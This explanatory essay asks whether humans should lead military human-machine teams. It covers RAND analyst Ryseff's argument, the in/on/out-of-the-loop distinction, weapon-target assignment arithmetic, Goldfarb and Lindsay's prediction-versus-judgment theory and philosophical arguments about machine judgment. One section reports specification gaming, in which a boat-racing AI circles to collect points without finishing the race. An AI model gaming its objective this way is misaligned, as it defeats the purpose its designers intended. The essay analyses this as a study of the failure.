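# Should humans lead military human-machine teams? The argument that only people can decide which objectives matter

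## What does it mean for humans to be the dominant partner?

A human-machine team, in military usage, is a group of people and AI systems or robots that divide a military task between them. Examples include a fighter pilot and the uncrewed aircraft that fly beside her, or an intelligence officer and the software that sorts his surveillance video. Nobody had to ask which partner was in charge until machines could find targets, propose plans and steer themselves. The dominant partner is the one that sets the objectives and limits and can overrule the other. According to an influential argument, this partner must be human because an AI can learn to achieve an objective but cannot know which objectives matter or why.

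The question has become practical, especially in the United States. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon wants to put the services' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army's acting secretary has ordered faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of crewed and uncrewed systems that work together. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the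 use of force.

### Tools, teammates and weapons

In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) define a team by a feedback loop in which each side changes what the other does, though not everyone accepts the word "team" for humans and machines. They give the example of operators who send a drone into contested airspace. The operators' orders limit what the drone can do, but it classifies targets without their help, and its output changes what they decide next. An artillery piece, by comparison, is only a tool, because its crew can predict what it will do and it produces no information that they must take into account.

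*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, taken from Berretta and colleagues, under which teammates share intents and mental models, trust each other, and swap roles as the work changes. A drone operator whose software recognises targets and relays them to the artillery does not meet it. Neither does Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for flagging objects in surveillance footage, which the paper places somewhere between a tool and a collaborator. The "loyal wingman", a highly autonomous aircraft that flies with a crewed one, comes closer but still falls short. Under this definition, the argument for human leadership oddly implies that the machine is a very advanced tool rather than a teammate, because it cannot share a force's intent if it cannot grasp why the force is fighting. Whether or not the machine counts as a teammate, the question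 of who should lead arises as soon as software has any influence on what a force attacks.

Much of that influence comes through decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or plans but formally leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program marks a missile launcher in drone footage, and an officer decides whether to pass the coordinates to the artillery. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on an international definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The technology predates the debate about it, as the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. That arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the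 US definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the example of software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike. This software selects and engages targets in the sense used in the Pentagon's definition, although it never leaves the ground. It is decision support as long as an officer must confirm each strike, but it becomes the deciding part of an autonomous weapon if that requirement is removed. The Pentagon's directive exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only recommends strikes may fall outside rules that would apply to it if one software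 setting were changed.

### Where the person stands

People who work on these systems describe a person's role in each attack as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. For example, a drone may circle and find a vehicle, but it does nothing more until its operator consents. A person on the loop can stop an attack, as when a warship's defences fire at incoming missiles automatically while a sailor watches, ready to shut them off. A person out of the loop has no part in the attack once the weapon is activated. Ukrainian intelligence describes one such weapon, the V2U, a munition that Russia fielded in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target when jamming has cut the radio link.

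An autonomous weapon can therefore have a person on the loop or none at all, and engineering alone does not determine which. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator on the loop, supervising it. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security observes that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its ability to do so.

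Armed forces can revise that choice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the drafters of the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine expect a move from current practice, in which a person initiates each action, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Standing US policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A second note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a weapon can meet this requirement with nobody in the loop, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use it.

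The "why" in that list matters because approving individual attacks is a small part of leading. Officers do most of their leading beforehand, with two old tools, commander's intent and rules of engagement. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result wanted, which guides subordinates when the plan fails. Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge so that supply trucks can cross the river by dawn, but finds the bridge destroyed and a shallow ford a mile upstream. A lieutenant who knows the purpose will secure the ford rather than wait at the bridge. Rules of engagement are orders that state when and against what a force may use violence. For example, sentries at a checkpoint may fire on a car only after the driver has ignored a warning and kept coming.

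Under the definition of the dominant partner, humans set the objective through their intent, set the limits through rules of engagement, and can overrule the machine by being in or on the loop. A person can hold some of these powers without the others. A crew that launches a munition into jammed airspace has set the objective and the limits but given up the power to overrule. An analyst who approves a program's proposed targets one at a time can veto them, but someone else, perhaps the engineer who wrote the scoring formula, has already decided what counts as a good target. Neither is fully dominant, even though the analyst is in the loop.

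### Ryseff's argument

James Ryseff, a policy analyst at the research institute RAND, makes the case for keeping people dominant in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), an essay published that November in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. He objects that most military plans for human-machine teams use robots to replace people in dangerous jobs such as reconnaissance, breaching obstacles and clearing mines. He argues that this saves lives but does not change how a force fights, because the robots perform the same tasks. Larger gains, in his view, would come from combining abilities that people and machines do not share.

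He argues that machines often do better at tasks that involve huge quantities of data, accurate repetition, or reactions faster than a human's. He points to AI players that beat people at computer strategy games by coordinating thousands of dispersed units towards one goal, on a scale no single brain could follow. People often do better at tasks that depend on context and on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but never write down. For example, he says, an AI may be able to find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image, but it will not understand why they are there or what mission their commander has probably received.

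The gap matters to a commander who has to act on the image. Forty vehicles in a wood might be a reserve waiting to counterattack, a unit that has run out of fuel, or a decoy. The commander would strike the reserve, could perhaps bypass the stranded unit, and should ignore the decoy.

Ryseff then extends the thought from the battlefield to grand strategy. Algorithms can calculate that a state can defeat an adversary; they will never understand which adversaries it should defeat, or why. No data set will capture all the human knowledge that war involves. He concludes that the Defense Department should ensure that people remain the dominant partner in every team, since "only humans will understand which objectives are the most important to achieve". (His other recommendations, on AI explanations and on complementary skills, concern how to make teams perform.)

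Ryseff treats both examples as cases of context that machines lack, but they raise different kinds of question. Why the vehicles are in the wood is a question of fact about the enemy commander's plans, and better data might answer it. Which adversary a country should fight depends on what outcomes are worth, and it is far less clear that data could answer that. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay would call the first a matter of prediction and the second a matter of judgment. Evidence that software had become good at inferring enemy plans would therefore weaken Ryseff's first example but not his second.

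Ryseff's wording also gets stronger as the essay goes on. He writes that people "often hold an advantage" in tasks that need context, but by the end he claims that "only" people understand objectives and that machines "never" will. Kaushal and colleagues divide the strengths of humans and machines in much the same way, but say that humans "generally" outperform machines on high-context work. A general tendency is a good reason to give people that work today, but it doesn't show that machines will never understand objectives. Ryseff supports that claim with illustrations and an appeal to the nature of war. The experiments he cites are about whether explanations from an AI help its users.

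Ryseff writes that people will keep the dominant role because their knowledge and context "add the greatest value" to the team, but the member who contributes most does not always lead. When a patrol stops to talk with village elders, the interpreter may supply nearly everything the patrol learns, but the sergeant is still in command. The essay also shifts between predicting that people will stay dominant and recommending that the department ensure it, which would be unnecessary if the prediction were reliable.

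### Three claims in one conclusion

"Humans should be the dominant partner" can rest on any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The capability claim is that an AI cannot judge which objectives matter. The performance claim is that teams fight better when people lead them. The authority claim is that people ought to decide even if machines could decide as well or better. Ryseff's essay doesn't distinguish between them, though any one could be true while the other two are false.

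In a variant of the warship example, the crew cannot interrupt the defensive system once the shooting starts. The software ranks the incoming missiles and fires at them in order. It does not understand why the ship is worth saving, so the capability claim is true of it. Yet the ship may be more likely to survive if no sailor can override the sequence, and because the targets are unmanned missiles, it is hard to see what moral principle would require a person to control the firing order. The Pentagon already exempts such defences from the review by senior officials that it requires for most other autonomous weapons, at least when an operator can still intervene.

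The performance claim could be true even if planning software weighed objectives as soundly as a brigade's commander and nobody had a moral claim to a human decision. The brigade might still fight better under the commander, because enemy jamming cuts off the software's data or because frightened soldiers move faster for an officer they know. Human leadership would then be a matter of efficiency, and the army could drop it once the radio links improved. Ryseff himself gives a reason not to take this claim for granted, reporting that people often work with AI in ways that make the team worse at a task than the AI alone. If that carried over to combat, he warns, the Pentagon would have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and ceding an advantage to adversaries with fewer scruples. His case for human-led teams, which some writers call "centaurs" in contrast to machine-led "minotaurs",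 therefore depends on designing those teams well.

The closest parallel for authority is civilian control of the armed forces. A general may judge better than an elected minister whether an offensive is worth launching, and the army might win more often if the general made the final decision. Many people would still say that the minister should decide, because the minister answers to the voters whose sons and daughters will fight. The same reasoning can also apply if a machine takes the general's place. Someone who holds this view can accept every benchmark result in the machine's favour and still insist on human control. Ryseff comes close to this view only once, where he says that operators who can choose and control outcomes will help to ensure that armed forces use AI ethically. The rest of his case depends on what machines can understand and how well teams fight.

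## Where does the objective come from when a machine optimises?

Ryseff's contrast between calculating how to win and knowing which fights are worth winning has a parallel in the mathematics of optimisation. An optimiser searches a set of options for the one with the best score. Before it can start, it needs the options, the facts that determine where each one leads, and an objective function, which is the formula that scores outcomes. A car's route planner, for example, has a road map, live traffic data and an instruction to minimise travel time. It will find the fastest way to the airport, but searching more roads will not reveal whether the driver would accept ten more minutes to avoid a toll.

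### Three interceptors and a hospital

The standard military example is the weapon-target assignment problem, which is to decide which weapons should fire at which targets. Specialists in operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources, have studied it since the 1950s. An attacker wants to leave as little of value standing as possible. A defender has too few interceptors to protect every site well from incoming missiles. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies*, give each site a value and look for the allocation that maximises the expected value of the sites that survive.

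In the simplest case, one missile is heading for each site and will destroy it unless an interceptor stops it. The defender then maximises the sum, over all threatened sites, of

V × (1 − the chance that every interceptor sent there misses)

where V is the site's value to the defender. If each interceptor succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n of them all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ.

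Suppose a commander has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and one missile is heading for each of an airfield, a power station and a hospital. She values the airfield at 10 and the power station at 4. One interceptor saves a site with probability 0.7, and two save it with probability 0.91, because both miss only 9 times in 100. The best allocation then depends on the hospital's value:

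| Interceptors at airfield / power station / hospital | Expected value saved, hospital worth 2 | Expected value saved, hospital worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 / 0 | **11.9** | 11.9 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 11.2 | **12.6** |
| 2 / 0 / 1 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| 1 / 2 / 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

If the hospital is worth 2, the program leaves it undefended. If it is worth 4, each site gets one interceptor. Hosein and Athans prove that sending each interceptor in turn to wherever it adds the most value solves problems like this one. The first adds 7 at the airfield and the second adds 2.8 at the power station. The third would add 2.1 as a backup at the airfield, where it helps only if the first one misses. At the hospital, it would add 0.7 times the hospital's value. These amounts are equal when the hospital is worth 3, so the program's choice changes at that value.

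Radar can show that a missile is heading for the hospital, test firings can establish the interceptors' success rate, and a health ministry can count the beds, but no such measurement can settle whether the hospital's value is above or below 3. Someone has to decide how much a hospital is worth relative to an airfield. Only the ratios matter, since doubling all three values would leave the allocation unchanged. The commander's judgment can also be quite rough, because any value for the hospital between 3 and about 13 leads to one interceptor each.

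The thresholds themselves depend on facts. If better interceptors succeeded nine times in ten, a backup at the airfield would add much less, and the program would defend the hospital as soon as it was worth more than 1. If a commander had valued the hospital at 2 all along, the program would start to defend it without any change in her values. The enemy's plan matters too. Suppose a second missile is heading for the power station, so that the defender must stop both to save it. With the hospital still at 2, the best plan sends two interceptors to the airfield, one to the hospital and none to the power station. Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence, which gives up some sites entirely to save others. In both cases the values stay fixed while new facts change the decision, and software is good at updating decisions in this way.

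### Can a planner avoid setting values?

In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Norkin (2026) suggests that defenders who find the relative value of sites hard to estimate can instead maximise the probability of stopping every attacker. Under this objective, any plan in the original example that leaves a site uncovered scores zero, while sending one interceptor to each site scores 0.343 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The program will therefore send one interceptor to the hospital whether it is full of patients or empty.

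The new formula removes the three values but still rests on a strong judgment about what matters, because it treats losing one site as just as bad as losing all three. A commander who would give up an empty hospital to keep her fighters flying should not use it.

Other choices are easy to overlook because they look technical. Norkin also describes versions that subtract the cost of the weapons fired. If keeping an interceptor for tomorrow's raid is worth 2.5 on the commander's scale, she should not fire the third one to gain 2.1 today. Another version sets a minimum probability of hitting particular targets. If she required at least a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile aimed at the hospital, a hospital valued at 2 would still get its interceptor, but the expected value would fall by 0.7. Researchers have not agreed on a single objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists earlier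 work that maximised the destruction of targets, protected defensive assets or reduced the cost of the weapons used.

Computers have become far better at the search. In 2007, according to the abstract of *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, no exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Norkin's method finds an approximate solution for 14 targets and 65 weapons in under a fifth of a second on a laptop, and he cites 2025 work on solving large cases in seconds. This progress doesn't help set the hospital's value, which the solver needs as an input. In American practice, that input can come from well outside the air defence unit. Under a US Army manual hosted by The Black Vault, civil authorities nominate non-military sites for protection, and officials must rank them against military sites "at the highest levels".

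Language models can work from a description of the situation rather than a formula, which might seem to change where the objective comes from. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, tested one at the German Aerospace Center in a simulation with ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three defended sites. A conventional program adds up distance, closing speed, threat level and mission relevance, using weights tuned by an engineer. Autenrieb and Ostermann instead gave the data without weights to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which proposed which interceptor should pursue which target. The interceptors stopped every target, and the older algorithms did about as well.

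The researchers still supplied the values, however. In their sample prompt, they rated the three sites at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and instructed the model to put high-priority sites first. The model took over trade-offs that the engineer used to settle by setting weights, such as between a short flight path and an urgent threat. The test of priorities was also easy, because there were as many interceptors as targets and the targets did not manoeuvre, so the model never had to choose which site to abandon.

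### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) base a theory of how AI will affect armed forces on this division between facts and values. They later published a peer-reviewed version, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021). They break a decision into four parts. Data come in from the world. Prediction uses the data to fill in missing information, whether by recognising an object in an image or forecasting an event. Judgment determines what outcomes are worth, and action carries out the choice. Officers will recognise the sequence as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), although Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that in real organisations the steps run in parallel and feed back into each other.

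In the missile example, the radar tracks are data. Working out which site each missile will hit, and how likely an interceptor is to stop it, is prediction. The values of 10, 4 and 2 are judgment, and the launch is the action. Lindsay gives an everyday example in his later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A weather program can give the chance of rain. But whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet compared with carrying one, so two people with the same forecast can make different choices without either being wrong.

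The economic part of the argument concerns complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and therefore more butter. Machine learning lets organisations make predictions for less money, so they will make more of them, and each one raises the question of what to do about it. If a new radar could track three hundred missiles instead of three, a defender would have to judge the value of many more places. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that human judgment becomes more valuable as AI spreads, and that reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

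The conclusion that better machine prediction makes human judgment more valuable depends on whether machines can also judge. If they could, the economic argument would not apply in the same way, and the value of human judgment would fall too. Goldfarb and Lindsay rule this out by treating current AI as a technology of prediction, which was a natural description in 2020, when their examples were image recognition, translation and Go. Even if only people can judge, greater demand for judgment does not necessarily mean that more people will make the judgments, because one person's decision can sometimes cover thousands of cases.

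In war, they argue, the highest act of judgment is defining the objective function, which combines positive objectives with negative limits, or rules of engagement. An air defence commander might want to protect as much value as possible while never firing at an aircraft that is transmitting a civilian transponder code. The program maximises the objective, but the limit rules out some options however well they score. They argue that both the objectives and the limits are matters of political preference and moral value, where AI is "of little help". They expect AI to be more useful in managing operations, which mixes prediction with judgment, but they doubt it can replace the leader's work of giving soldiers a common purpose.

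Goldfarb and Lindsay then sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgment is. Machines have the advantage where data is plentiful and the judgment is already defined, as in logistics and administration. An army knows what it wants from its spare-parts system and has years of records to learn from. People have the advantage where data is sparse and the judgment is difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay give strategy and command as examples. A government deciding whether to accept a ceasefire has few comparable cases to consult and may be divided over what it wants.

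The mixed cases are harder. When data is plentiful but judgment is difficult, as in intelligence and planning, they recommend human-machine teams in which software sifts the reports while people guide it, check it and decide what the results are worth. When the judgment is clearly defined but data is sparse, automation becomes dangerous because the machine pursues a precise goal using bad predictions. Their example is an autonomous weapon that mistakenly fires on civilians or friendly troops. Even if the weapon's objective matches the operator's exactly, to target only enemy soldiers, it may still mistake a farmer for one.

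The theory is therefore a narrower argument for human leadership than Ryseff's conclusion. It supports full automation of some tasks, and its warning about targeting errors concerns poor data, which better sensors might fix. The only role it gives people that more data would not remove is making difficult judgments.

### Judgment in advance

People can exercise judgment before the moment of decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if people can define precisely the conditions under which a machine should take an action, one act of judgment can cover many cases. Lindsay puts the condition as "if X then Y". Someone must be able to say in advance what to do when X happens, and there must be enough data to tell whether X has happened. The machine then only has to recognise X, which is a prediction.

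With the warship's automatic defences, for example, somebody decided long before the attack that the ship was worth more than the ammunition. Every later shot applies that decision, and asking a sailor to make it again each time would add delay and probably nothing else. When people make the judgment in advance, they can therefore automate the action without leaving the judgment to the machine. Judging in advance also tends to move power up the chain of command, as Goldfarb and Lindsay observe, because a commander at the top can settle a question once for every machine in the force.

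They use medicine to show where this stops working. Some diagnoses lead to a clear treatment, so a developer could specify it in advance. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies much more with the patient, so it is better to show a doctor the prediction and let her decide. The right priority for the hospital in the missile example can also change with the circumstances. A rule that gives it high priority is sensible until its staff have evacuated the patients, or until the army has moved a command post into the basement. The planner could add an exception for each of these cases, but would have to anticipate them.

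War makes it difficult to define an objective for a machine. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay lists eight conditions that favour machine learning, including clear feedback and definable goals. In war, he writes, goals are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving". An opponent also has an interest in making the machine's rule fail. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, for example by presenting targets that are morally harder to attack.

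The history of missile defence suggests that a clear goal isn't enough either. Lindsay recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on battle software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The software had a clear purpose, but Parnas objected that its designers would have to make assumptions about weapons and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of an attack, and that no realistic test was possible beforehand. Programmers correct such mistakes in ordinary military software in the field, and he noted that some had flown out to ships by helicopter to do it. A war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. His case belongs with the targeting errors in Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, because people had made the judgment but lacked the data to apply it safely.

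### When the score and the purpose come apart

Even with good data, an objective function can poorly express what its author wanted. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system earns a high score by satisfying the literal formula while defeating its purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a well-known example. They trained an AI player on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the score to maximise.

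The AI player found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. The program had succeeded at the task as the researchers had written it. They had assumed that a player who scored well would also win the race, but the program searched more widely than people do and found a way to score highly without finishing.

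An air defence unit could make the same mistake by scoring itself on the number of missiles it shoots down, which seems a natural measure. In the version of the example where two missiles are heading for the power station and one each for the airfield and the hospital, the highest expected count with three interceptors is 2.1. Any plan that fires at three different missiles achieves it, including one that ignores the missile heading for the airfield. That plan saves an expected value of only 3.4, against 10.5 for the best plan, which puts two interceptors on the airfield's missile and would get a lower count. People are prone to this mistake too, and Lindsay observes that military organisations tend to fall back on measuring their own performance when their goals are unclear.

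A distinction in Carl von Clausewitz's *On War* (1832) helps to explain where such scores go wrong. The Prussian general separated the political purpose of a war (*Zweck*), which is what a state intends to achieve by fighting, from the aim within the war (*Ziel*), which is what its forces try to achieve to serve that purpose. The purpose should determine both the aim and the effort spent on it. Sometimes purpose and aim coincide, as when a state goes to war for a province and its army sets out to take it. In other cases the purpose offers no suitable military aim, and commanders have to adopt a substitute that will serve it. For instance, a government that wants a neighbour to stop arming rebels might order its army to seize a border town as a bargaining chip. If the neighbour does not care about the town, the army can take it and the neighbour may still go on arming the rebels.

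An objective function usually encodes an aim, and whoever writes it assumes that achieving the aim will serve the purpose behind it. American targeting procedure also starts with the purpose. The cycle in the Joint Chiefs of Staff guide begins with the end state and the commander's objectives, then develops and ranks targets. The airfield's value of 10 might rest on the belief that its fighters will keep enemy bombers away from the capital until peace talks begin. If the talks collapse, or the fighters move to another base, the 10 is out of date, and a solver that still uses it will keep protecting the airfield as if nothing had changed.

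The distinction also complicates the line between prediction and judgment. How many days of air cover the capital would lose with the airfield is a question of fact, and software might answer it better than a general could. Much of an objective function is of this kind. The airfield, for instance, is valuable for what it contributes to something else, and the size of that contribution is a prediction. Prediction is insufficient only at the end of the chain, where someone asks whether holding the capital is worth the lives that will be lost. A machine could therefore take over many decisions that officers now call judgment without settling what the war is for. Ryseff's claim about objectives covers both kinds of decision, but the formal argument supports it only for those at the end of the chain.

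### A value from somewhere

Even when a machine optimises, the argument supports human leadership less than it seems to. The program needs a value for the hospital before it can decide whether to defend it, but the mathematics does not require a human to supply that value. A value of 4 produces the same allocation whether it came from a minister, a table left over from last year's exercise or another program.

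A program could infer a commander's priorities from her past decisions. If she sent the third interceptor to the hospital every time in earlier exercises, though a backup at the airfield would have added 2.1, the program could conclude that the hospital is worth at least 3 to her. The number would still reflect a human's preferences, although nobody had typed it in. The language model in Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation went a small step further by making trade-offs for which nobody had set weights.

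Goldfarb and Lindsay write that each prediction "requires a human to decide on payoff structures". Their division of a decision into four parts shows only that something must decide on the payoff structures. Their claim that a human must do so rests on a separate premise, that machines have no understanding of why their predictions matter. They state this premise, but the division does not prove it. Ryseff's "only humans" claim needs the same premise, and the evidence for it has to come from what AI systems do when asked to weigh one objective against another.

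## Can an AI judge which objectives matter?

To defend Ryseff's claim that "only humans" can judge which objectives matter, someone has to identify something this judgment requires and show that people have it and machines cannot. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed four candidates: values that cannot be derived from facts, knowledge that nobody can write down, a stake in the outcome, and membership of the community that will fight the war. Ryseff appeals to unwritten knowledge, but his conclusion would be stronger if any of the other three held up.

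### Facts, intelligence and values

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. He also argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person can use reason to work out how to get what she wants, but the desire has to come from something else. Two ministers who accept the same forecast of 4,000 dead and a province recovered could vote opposite ways on going to war without either making an error of fact or logic.

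Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a related claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could plan campaigns better than any general staff even if its only final goal were to calculate more decimal places of pi. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so his thesis can hold even if Hume's account of motivation is wrong.

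Neither argument shows that only humans can decide which objectives matter. Hume was writing about people, and a general who has read every intelligence report still can't deduce from them that a province is worth 4,000 lives, just as a program can't. Her values come from her upbringing, her temperament and the people she loves, while any priorities a machine has would come from its designers and its training. According to the orthogonality thesis, those priorities could be terrible or humane, however clever the machine is. Rejecting Hume doesn't help Ryseff either, because if reasoning can discover moral facts, a machine that reasons well might discover them too.

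### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus made a similar point against the AI of his day, which worked from explicit rules and lists of facts. A rule does not determine when it applies, so a program needs a second rule for that, then a third for applying the second, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they are always in a situation, with a body, habits and concerns that make some things stand out. For example, a sergeant on patrol might halt because the street feels wrong, and work out only later that it was market day and the stalls were shut.

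This was a strong objection to programs built from rules. It is weaker against machine learning, because a neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Phones now routinely recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example. People's actions may still reflect knowledge they cannot put into words, and software can learn from those actions. Ryseff writes that no data set will ever "fully capture" the tacit knowledge in war, but no officer has all of it either, and a newly appointed defence minister may have very little.

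The objection still holds where tacit knowledge leaves no data to learn from. The sergeant's unease is seldom recorded, and wars are too rare and too varied to supply many examples. But this limits what particular systems have learned so far, and the limit varies by task. Much tacit knowledge also concerns the facts of a situation, such as whether an ambush is waiting in the village, rather than whether the village is worth holding. Goldfarb and Lindsay would class knowledge of such facts as prediction.

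Dreyfus partly foresaw the move to learning systems. In the introduction to a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had something like a human body. His objection is therefore more about whether anything matters to a machine than about what it knows.

### Having something at stake

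Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He defined deciding as calculation, which programmers can in principle automate, and argued that choosing takes judgment, which people acquire by living a human life among other people. Given weights for delay and cost, a program could decide which of two bridges to destroy, but someone would still have to choose whether the delay justified killing the families who were crossing. Because nobody knew how to make computers wise, Weizenbaum concluded that people should not yet give them tasks that demanded wisdom.

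The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning" and grants that they do it superbly. He reserves "judgment" for deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting in it. Suppose a planning program's map lists a school as empty. The program treats that entry like any other input. An officer who sees washing hung out behind the building will stop the strike, because she cares whether there are children inside and uses the map only to find that out.

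Of the four candidates, this comes closest to what Ryseff means by understanding why objectives matter. The stake cannot be a personal interest, though. Courts disqualify a judge who owns shares in a company whose case she is hearing. Smith asks for care about how things turn out, which many people in command have lacked. He treats judgment as an ideal that people have to grow into and often fail to reach. He also leaves open that somebody may one day build a machine that reaches it, so his argument counts against present machines but doesn't support Ryseff's "never".

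No agreed test exists for whether a system cares about anything, but researchers can check for some of the behaviour they would expect if it did. An adviser who cared about civilian deaths should give them roughly the same weight from one day to the next, and should ask what a war is meant to achieve before recommending it.

### Whose ends are they?

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by ranking skills according to the ends they serve. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves generalship, and generalship serves politics, which determines the purpose of all the others. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can transfer its power but not its will, so an officer can carry out what citizens have decided but cannot decide for them. On this view, the aims of a war belong to the political community that will fight it, pay for it and live with the result.

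Rousseau's argument works, but it supports a different claim from Ryseff's, namely that certain people ought to decide which objectives matter, however capable machines turn out to be. It excludes machines because they are not members of the community, and it excludes most people for the same reason. A retired Norwegian general might understand a Chilean border dispute better than anyone in Santiago, but he would still have no right to set Chile's war aims.

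It also applies only to final goals. Legislatures often set a goal and let another body pursue it, as when they give a central bank an inflation target. A government could set a goal for a machine in the same way.

### Working down from a higher objective

Most arguments in a headquarters are about lesser objectives, and a machine may be able to work out how much each one matters if someone gives it the higher objective they serve. Suppose the government in the missile example wants its capital to hold out until peace talks end. Planning software estimates an 80 per cent chance of this if the airfield, the power station and the hospital all survive. The estimate falls to 50 per cent without the airfield, 68 per cent without the power station, and 74 per cent without the hospital, which returns wounded soldiers to their units.

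The losses are 30, 12 and 6 percentage points, or 10 to 4 to 2. Those are the values the commander assigned by hand in the original example, and here the program has derived them from a single instruction and a good deal of prediction. (The sum is this simple only if losing one site does not change how much the others matter.)

The hospital's value of 2, however, reflects only the soldiers it sends back to the front. Patients who will never fight again add nothing to it, because the instruction mentioned only the capital. If the government cares about those patients, it has to tell the program how many of them would justify a one-point drop in the capital's chances. When a machine works out the lower values from the objective at the top, people have fewer values to set, but anything they omit at the top is also missing from every value below.

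### Learning objectives from behaviour

A program can try to infer people's values from their behaviour instead of asking for them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, describes a standard method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each state of affairs, and the machine searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make it sensible.

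The program needs a record of what an expert did in each situation and a model of where every available action would have led. It then looks for rewards under which, each time,

expected total reward after the expert's action ≥ expected total reward after any alternative.

Every recorded choice narrows the range of values a commander could be placing on an objective. In the missile example, suppose she sent her third interceptor to the hospital instead of using it as a backup at the airfield. That shows she valued the hospital at 3 or more. If on another day she has one interceptor left and protects the power station, which she values at 4, then she values the hospital at 4 or less. Together, the two choices show that the hospital's value to her is between 3 and 4, without anyone having to ask her.

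Behaviour never singles out one set of goals. Ng and Russell point out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because if nothing matters, any action is as good as any other. They therefore prefer rewards under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. That is a sensible convention, but the researchers chose it themselves, and it provides no information about the expert.

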